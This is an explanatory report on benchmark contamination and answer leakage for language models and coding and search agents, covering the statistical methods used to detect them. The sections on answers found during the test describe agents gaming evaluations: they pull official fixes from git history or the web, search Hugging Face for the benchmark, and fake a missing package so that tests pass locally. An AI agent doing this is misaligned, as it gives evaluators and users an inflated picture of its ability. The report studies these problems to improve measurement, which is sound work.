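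The effect varied between benchmarks. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Training on reworded MBPP tasks raised accuracy by 7 points on unseen MBPP tasks and from 55.3% to 67.0% on HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems. Because the gain carried over to another benchmark, it is more like learning to program than remembering a test.

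## Answers found during the test

A model that receives only the text of a question has to rely on what it learned in training. Tools also make run-time leakage possible, because an agent with a web browser or a command line can find the answer during the test, even if the benchmark came out after the model's training ended.

### Where the answers are

Tests built from old bug reports are especially exposed because the repairs are already public. An agent can find the repair on the project's website, or sometimes in its working folder. The task starts from the code before the repair, but the project's version history, which stores every change, still contains the repair unless someone deletes it. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to fix bluemonday, a program that removes malicious code from web text. The agent searched the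 history for the issue number, found a change that matched the official repair, and followed it almost line for line to produce a patch that passed the tests.

Other leaks come from the test software. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, found 60 training environments that gave the model some form of the reference answer, often in feedback or an error message.

A small clue can lead an agent to search for the answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a task based on a 2019 bug in the program jq. The agent could not reproduce the bug because the container held a newer, repaired copy of jq, so it concluded that someone had already fixed the problem and went looking for the fix. The paper also describes an agent that found a web page with a task's hidden tests and official repair.

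### Copies of benchmarks on the web

Scale AI's *Search-Time Data Contamination* tested three Perplexity search agents in 2025. It counted a question as affected if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. This happened on about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 2% to 4% in GPQA and 1% in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, so the rate depends heavily on the search tool.

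When the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions, accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam would fall by only about 0.5 points. Copies on other sites could make the total effect larger. Limiting the search to pages older than the benchmark also lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, though this may have removed some legitimate sources.

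Wang and colleagues distinguish between search results that only point to a benchmark or exam site, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. They tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open search agent, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, one of the older sets, it retrieved an explicit answer for 24% of questions. The agent's current answer was right 19% of the time when the leaked answer appeared and 79% of the time one step later. This exaggerates the jump, because steps at which the agent had not yet given an answer counted as wrong. Finding a page that was only related to the benchmark did not reliably help.

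Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage can raise scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. But they found that the agent retrieved explicit answers to only three of those questions, which would account for about 2 points. Exposure can also be common without changing a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical test, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

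BrowseComp's 1,266 questions require searching the web, so evaluators can't prevent models from finding leaked answers by turning search off. In a March 2026 correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that an improved check had flagged 11 answers, or 0.9% of the questions, in a multi-agent setup. After Anthropic blocked the leaking sources and reran those questions, eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to 85.94%. For the best single-agent setup, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers wrong without a rerun, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

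### Published fixes on coding tests

Leakage has affected coding tests much more. In 2026 Cursor, a company that sells AI coding software, studied 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting. Cursor used a second model to classify each attempt from its log, without showing it whether the attempt had passed. Jain reports that the second model classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving the known fix instead of working it out. Across all 731 attempts, the agent found the fix on the web in 57% and in the project's history in 9%.

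Cursor then removed the history and blocked all network access except downloads from approved package registries, which supply the libraries that programs depend on. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6's score changed by less than a point. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results and prefers tests built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. But it had little reason to exaggerate its own model's drop, which was the largest in the study. A bigger problem is that the restrictions also blocked legitimate help, such as online documentation, so losing access to the answers may not explain the whole drop. The 63% figure also depends on the auditing model's judgement.

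An agent that retrieves a fix may also be able to solve the task without it. If 63% of the successes used a retrieved fix, those attempts contributed about 55 points to Opus 4.8's score of 87.1%. The restrictions lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently still pass about three-quarters of those tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. One leading model had copied published solutions on 351 tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of those (68%) when they blocked GitHub. Some of the successes under these restrictions may come from memory, since the fixes were public before the models were trained.

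Leakage can also make progress between models look faster than it is. The table gives Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has tasks in several programming languages.

| Model and reasoning setting | Usual access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
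| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

With the usual access, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points. Under the restrictions its lead was 6 points, and Composer 2.5 dropped from second place to last.

Other studies also find that leakage raises scores, but they differ on which models it helps. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) removed only the later history from SWE-bench Pro and ran each model five times. Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, although Cursor had found almost no change in that model's score with stricter controls. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3.3 points. When the history was available, GPT-5.4 had opened the official repair there on 5.3% of tasks, the highest share of any model. Yet VentureBeat reports that in Datacurve's audit of 30 tasks, GPT-5.4 never looked up the repair in the history, while about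 25% of Opus 4.6's passes relied on doing so.

Differences in prompts and scaffolds could explain much of this. Gupta and colleagues encouraged Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls, which may have led them to explore more. When the researchers told two Qwen models to inspect the history, the models scored 17 and 21 points higher than they did with the later history removed. Cursor also saw more attempts to retrieve answers when it told the model to keep working. A model that tends to look up answers in one setup may therefore not do so in another.

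*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) kept the scaffold the same and removed the later history from 300 SWE-bench Multilingual tasks. None of the eight models scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points and Kimi 2.6's by 5.

### When looking things up is the skill

If a bug in an open-source library has a published fix, looking it up and applying it is usually sensible, and a company would want its agent to do so. But nobody has published fixes for new bugs in the company's own code, so a score that depends on retrieved fixes will overstate how well the agent can repair them.

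Shao and colleagues argue that a score can mislead even if the agent followed every rule. They check whether the test made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether its score then overstated the ability being measured. Where they have a comparison score, they calculate the overstatement as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. If Cursor's restrictions removed only shortcuts, G for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro would be 0.871 − 0.730, or 0.141.

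One example is a task about sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. The task referred to a published design with the fewest possible comparisons, and an agent got full marks by writing out that design. This answer would satisfy an engineer who needed a sorting network, but it is not evidence that the agent can discover an algorithm.

Search agents are tested on finding evidence, not the benchmark's answer key. The two are harder to tell apart when a benchmark takes its questions from published articles. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources instead of the whole web, had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in the medical database PubMed, Wang and colleagues found a leakage rate of 78%. A doctor would want a research tool to find the relevant article, but if the test is meant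 to measure how well a model interprets the evidence, an article that states the conclusion gives away the answer.

### What prevention costs

Removing a project's history is simple, but earlier changes can help programmers work out when and why a bug appeared. *SWE-sweep* (2026), in which agents search for bugs as well as fix them, provides neither history nor internet access. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a study of finding the causes of faults in vehicle software, keeps a limited part of the earlier history, which is more realistic, and still hides the answer by removing everything from the repair onwards.

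An agent with internet access can still find the answer after the history is cleaned. In one audit of cleaned tasks, *Avalon-M1* found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the project or its repair from GitHub. Dan and colleagues therefore block every connection except the one to the model. They also turn off search tools that run on a company's servers, because blocking the container's network does not affect them.

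Blocking network access can lead agents to take other shortcuts. Some agents that couldn't download a software package made a fake version outside their patch. The tests then passed in the agent's own container, but failed when Dan and colleagues applied the patch to a clean copy. Complete isolation also removes legitimate information. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) forbids agents to fetch web pages and accepts that they can't open links or images in a bug report. For some agents, it also marks a successful attempt as failed if the log contains certain commands for reading the change history, which could penalise an agent that looked only at old changes.

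In *VulnBump* (2026), agents replace insecure software packages in real projects, which often requires reading about what changed between versions. The benchmark blocks GitHub and several sites that copy its files but leaves most of the web open. Agents can still read upgrade guides on other sites, but not the release notes that many projects publish on GitHub.

Blocklists also miss copies that nobody knows about. Benchmark makers sometimes add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark and exclude it from training data. Scale AI's researchers found that people had re-uploaded copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA with these strings removed. Requiring permission to download the original doesn't stop someone with permission from sharing it.

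Evaluators can leave an agent's tools unrestricted and read its logs afterwards to look for leaks. By reading logs, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic combines a blocklist with a model that reads every log, and people check the cases the model flags. Automatic checks can miss leaks. On one medical benchmark, the detector Wang and colleagues used found 83% of the explicit answer leaks that human reviewers had identified. Some commercial agents provide only a final report and a list of pages, so outsiders have much less to check.

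Agents can use the web and other tools normally on unpublished tasks, since there is no public answer to find. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks for errors, and publishing the logs for others to check may reveal the questions. Evaluators can instead keep writing new questions about recent events. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before it was created. Without search, every agent it tested scored below 2%. The questions are now on Hugging Face, so future search agents may find them.

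## Telling contamination from noise, difficulty and grading error

Evaluators often check for contamination by giving a model new questions of the same kind. If its score falls, the old test may have been in its training data. But the score may also fall because the new questions are harder, because there are too few of them to measure it reliably, or because the evaluator changed the harness or graded some answers wrongly. Testing each explanation requires a different comparison.

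| Possible cause of a lower score | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Contamination of the old test | Give both tests to a model that has not seen either |
| Harder new questions | Compare how people of similar ability did on both |
| Too few questions | Calculate the error from the choice of questions, or add more new tests |
| A changed harness | Rerun the old test with the new harness |
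| Faulty grading | Have experts recheck failures on both tests |

A second model, called a control, is useful because anything that affects both models equally cancels out:

excess fall = (M_old − M_new) − (C_old − C_new)

where M is the score of the model under suspicion and C is the control's score.

### From AIME 2024 to AIME 2025

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran small reasoning models ten times each on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using the same software and type of hardware. Most of the models were made by training an earlier model further with reinforcement learning, so the earlier model can serve as the control. The table gives average scores in percent and falls in percentage points. The standard error covers only variation between runs.

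| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Fall | Control's fall | Excess fall | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 2.3 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 28.0 | 8.8 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

The control for the first three models is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 20.7% on AIME 2024 and 8.7% on AIME 2025. LIMR beat it by 10 points on AIME 2024 but scored slightly below it on AIME 2025, so LIMR's score fell 10.9 points more. Variation between runs can't explain a difference that large, and harder questions could explain it only if they hurt LIMR much more than the control. Most likely, LIMR's extra training raised its AIME 2024 score in a way that did not carry over to new problems.

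That could happen without anyone training on the AIME 2024 answers. Developers may have chosen settings or a version of the model based on its AIME 2024 score. The training may also have drawn out answers the control had already memorized, since the control completed some AIME 2024 questions word for word when Wu and colleagues tested it. The control is therefore probably contaminated too, and the excess fall does not include contamination the two models share.

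DeepScaleR's score fell from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025 by almost the same amount as that of its control, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Its lead was 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025, so the benefit of its training carried over. The simplest explanation is that the 2025 problems were harder. However, if both models had inherited the same contamination, their scores would also fall together, so this comparison needs other evidence, such as human results.

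The standard errors in the table understate the uncertainty of testing on only thirty problems a year. LIMR's lead on AIME 2024 is three problems. Suppose its training turned three certain failures into certain successes and changed nothing else. By the variance formula, the choice of problems then adds a standard error of about 5.5 points, which brings the total standard error to about 6 points. An excess fall of 10.9 points would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The uncertainty would be smaller if the lead came from small gains on many problems.

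Low scores also make the fall hard to interpret, because the same proportional gain adds fewer points when the starting score is low. LIMR's AIME 2024 score was 1.48 times its control's. The same ratio on AIME 2025 would have given it 12.9%, about 5 points above its actual score, so by this measure only half of the excess fall needs explaining. Hochlehnert and colleagues also limited the Qwen mathematics models to 4,096 tokens, which could lower scores more on problems with long solutions.

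They conclude that reinforcement learning is very prone to overfitting, meaning gains specific to familiar tests. LIMR and Oat-Zero fit that description, but SimpleRL-Zoo, trained from the same Qwen model, had no excess fall. They also count FastCuRL as overfitted because its gain on AIME 2025 was not significant. But its excess fall was only one standard error, so the data don't establish that its gain was smaller in 2025.

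*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of a related training method, recommends repeating such experiments outside the Qwen family. The same advice applies here because all the models in the table descend from Qwen models.

### New competitions and human results

Existing models can't have been trained on the final versions of a new competition's problems. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models within hours or days of each competition and flagged any model released afterwards.

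They used human results to allow for differences in difficulty between years. Suppose contestants at a certain rank solved 60% of the problems in 2024 and 50% in 2025. A model that scores 50% in 2025 should score about 60% on the 2024 problems. If it scores 75%, the difference in difficulty doesn't explain the extra 15 points.

Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than expected from the human results, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. Harder questions in 2025 therefore can't fully explain the fall, unless difficulty rose much more for models than for people. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, a university-run competition. Balunovic and colleagues suggest that HMMT is less well known and so less likely to be in training data.

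Even a new competition can contain familiar problems. The researchers found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems online, but of only one HMMT problem. Most were easier problems, and the researchers judged that the overlap did not affect the overall results.

Their error bars are too narrow for conclusions about mathematics in general. They give GPT-5's average over four competitions as 91.25%, plus or minus 2.4 points, but that margin counts four attempts at each of 130 problems as 520 independent results. If GPT-5 got the same result on all four attempts at each problem, the margin would be 4.9 points. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids this mistake by using problems rather than attempts as the units in its significance tests. It also adds the February 2025 HMMT because of contamination in AIME 2024, but by October 2026 the HMMT problems had been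 public for 20 months.

Competitions also became too easy for the best models. Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) lists a best score of 98.13% in April, and the company has stopped running the test on new models. At that level, comparing scores between years can reveal little about contamination, since a contaminated model and a very strong one both score near 100%.

### Rewritten questions and altered numbers

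Evaluators can also write new questions to match an old test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K with a set called GSM1k. Some model families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. If the new problems had simply been harder, the leading models should have lost points too, though a small increase in difficulty might not have affected models that strong.

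Changing the details in existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) took 100 GSM8K questions and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions. The researchers took this as a sign that models don't really reason.

The dispute over this result is about what counts as noise. *GSM-Symbolic* compared the scores on the 50 new sets with the score on the 100 original questions. Its significance test treated the original score as exact. Suppose a model scores 80% on the originals and averages 77% on the new sets, with a standard deviation of 2 points between sets. The standard error of that average is 0.28 points, so the 3-point fall looks far too large to be noise. But the 80% comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of 4 points, which is larger than the fall.

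Critics proposed a test that allows for error in both scores. An ordinary test of that kind overstates the uncertainty because it treats the two sets of questions as unrelated, when every new question has the same structure as an original. The *GSM-Symbolic* researchers replied that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that takes the shared structure into account:

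log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × variant + u

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, "variant" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and u is the difficulty shared by all versions of one question. A negative β₁ means the model does worse on new versions than on originals of equal difficulty. The effect was significant for only eight of the 20 models, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests.

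The altered questions also tended to have larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question. The pencil question scores 3.6 with 17, 24 and 9, and would score 6.6 with 170, 240 and 90, although the reasoning is the same. Once they allowed for number size, half of the remaining effects were no longer significant. For five of the eight models, the effect also lost significance under all four alternative prompts, two of which had the model write a Python function instead of doing the arithmetic.

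This undermines the broad claim about reasoning, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With 100 underlying questions, a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected. Changing the numbers in a question also doesn't remove the advantage of having memorized the method.

### Dated problems

LiveCodeBench dates its problems, so evaluators can compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) reported a sharp drop for a DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters on problems published after August 2023, just before the model's release. GPT-4o's score also dropped after its November 2023 cutoff. Both drops occurred mainly on problems from LeetCode rather than those from the other two competition websites. LeetCode solutions may have been more common in the training data, but a change in LeetCode's problems could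 have had the same effect.

A drop in accuracy after a model's training cutoff is weak evidence of contamination by itself. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) had five leading models forecast real events whose outcomes became known only after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized them. Even so, four of the five did significantly better on the older half of the questions, which evaluators usually take as a sign of contamination. Models know more about the period close to their cutoff, and their knowledge then goes out of date. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five on the same few months of questions, the differences became small and insignificant.

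They also proved that scores and dates alone can't determine how much contamination has raised a score. If a model solves 70% of the problems published before its training cutoff, contamination could account for anywhere from none to all of those successes. An evaluator needs outside information, such as a suitable control model.

Later LiveCodeBench contests are harder, so Zhang and Stadie used the excess-fall formula. Their control models had cutoffs after the last problem and could have been trained on the whole test, but that gives no reason to expect their scores to fall suddenly at another model's cutoff. At their own cutoffs, GPT-4o had an excess fall of 9.0 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet one of 9.5. Neither had a significant excess fall at any of the other five dates tested, so a general change in difficulty is an unlikely cause.

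Results for four newer models were less clear. GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2 had excess falls close to zero, with margins of error of 6 to 8 points. DeepSeek-V3 had significant excess falls in April and May 2024 but not at its own cutoff in July. GPT-5's excess fall was −11.9 points. By the formula, this means its score held up better on later problems than the controls' did, although Zhang and Stadie describe it the other way round. A control is useful only if rising difficulty would affect it and the tested model equally, and here it apparently did not.

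Their clearest sign of contamination in a 2026 model came from comparing GPT-5.5's forecasts of past events with forecasts that two older OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage was significantly larger for events before its December 2025 cutoff. But only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff, and a similar comparison with models from other companies showed no significant effect.

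Problem dates help rule out contamination only if some problems are newer than the model's training data. LiveCodeBench's sixth release stops at April 2025, but *USA* (2026), a September study of training methods for agents, uses it and describes the dates as protection against contamination. All the problems in that release predate 2026, so their dates cannot rule out contamination for a model trained on data from that year.

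### Solving a task with a faulty test

An error in the answer key can expose contamination. Suppose the recorded answer to the pencil question were 471, a misprint for 417. A model that solved the problem would be marked wrong, and a model that answered 471 would probably have seen the answer key. If the recorded answer were 408 instead, matching it would be much weaker evidence of contamination, because a model could reach 408 by forgetting the loose pencils.

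GPT-5.2 solved the 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is evidence of this kind. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on the 500-task test. For the task that needed the unstated `edit_only` parameter, GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that it would implement the parameter and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

So GPT-5.2 had information that was not in the task description, but it may have learned this from Django's public release notes rather than from the benchmark. In other tasks, it could also have guessed some of the names from the project's usual style. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could change `edit_only` to an arbitrary name in the tests and the reference solution. A model that relied on memory would then fail, but it should pass again if the description included the new name. If a model still failed with the name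 supplied, it would lack the ability to make the repair.

Contamination and faulty tests can't always be treated separately. OpenAI found evidence that models which had seen a task were more likely to pass it because they knew its unstated requirements. Correcting the tests would let other models pass too, which would reduce the benefit of having seen the answer.

### Fresh, private and public tests

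Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Benchmarks* how they retired MathArena's competition tests because of saturation and contamination. Their main replacement for short-answer problems is ArXivMath, which takes questions from new mathematics papers every month and retires each set after three months. They report that a model almost always scores about the same on sets from before and after its release, which suggests that contamination has little effect so far.

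Small monthly sets still give noisy results. The August set had 57 questions, and the September and October sets had 100 between them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 64.2% in September to 45.7% in October, while the four other models in the published comparison fell by between 1 and 7 points. With about 50 questions a month, a fall of 18.5 points is just under two standard errors, so chance could explain it. Each new set also costs about $100 in model fees and takes a day of human review to create. Testing every model adds to the cost, and Dekoninck and colleagues skipped July for lack of funds.

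Frequent revision makes it hard to compare scores over time. In August 2026, ArXivMath began to favour questions that had been open problems, gave models local computing tools and replaced its answer-checking program with a language model. Any of these changes could explain a difference in scores between June and August. Dekoninck and colleagues tested the new grader on all the earlier sets and found that it agreed with the correct marks on 99.65% of responses, which largely rules out grading as a cause. They also found that the choice of scaffold made little difference, but we can't infer from this how adding tools affects scores on a test that had none.

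Item response theory puts models on one scale by estimating how each would have done on questions it never attempted. This requires some models to have taken both old and new question sets. Retired sets still contribute to the estimates, so a contaminated score on an old set could raise a model's estimated score on a new one.

Private questions need replacing less often, but outsiders have to trust the benchmark's owner. Balunovic and colleagues object that FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are expensive, hard for others to verify and open to selected companies. Humanity's Last Exam needed a $500,000 prize pool. FrontierMath's makers corrected many faulty problems only after developers had begun to report scores, which supports the concern about verification. OpenAI nevertheless favours tests written privately by experts, because even a careful audit can't remove a published solution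 from training data.

Publishing a benchmark's questions and the models' responses, as MathArena does, makes errors easier to find but also makes it easier to train models for the test. MathArena's creators used their method on older papers to make almost 6,000 training questions, and training a small model on these raised its ArXivMath score by 2.8 points. Other developers could do the same without seeing any test questions, and retiring old question sets would not prevent it.

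The same models can still do well on both public and private tests. Across 28 models, scores on ArXivMath and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath had a correlation of 0.95. A high correlation is easier to get when models differ widely in ability, so this one is of little use for comparing close rivals.

Evaluators can check for contamination more directly when a developer can see only part of a test. OpenAI can see only some of FrontierMath's problems, so Epoch AI can compare how OpenAI's models score on those problems and on the rest, using other developers' models to adjust for differences in difficulty. If OpenAI's models had an unusually large advantage on the problems the company can see, its access to them would be a likely reason.
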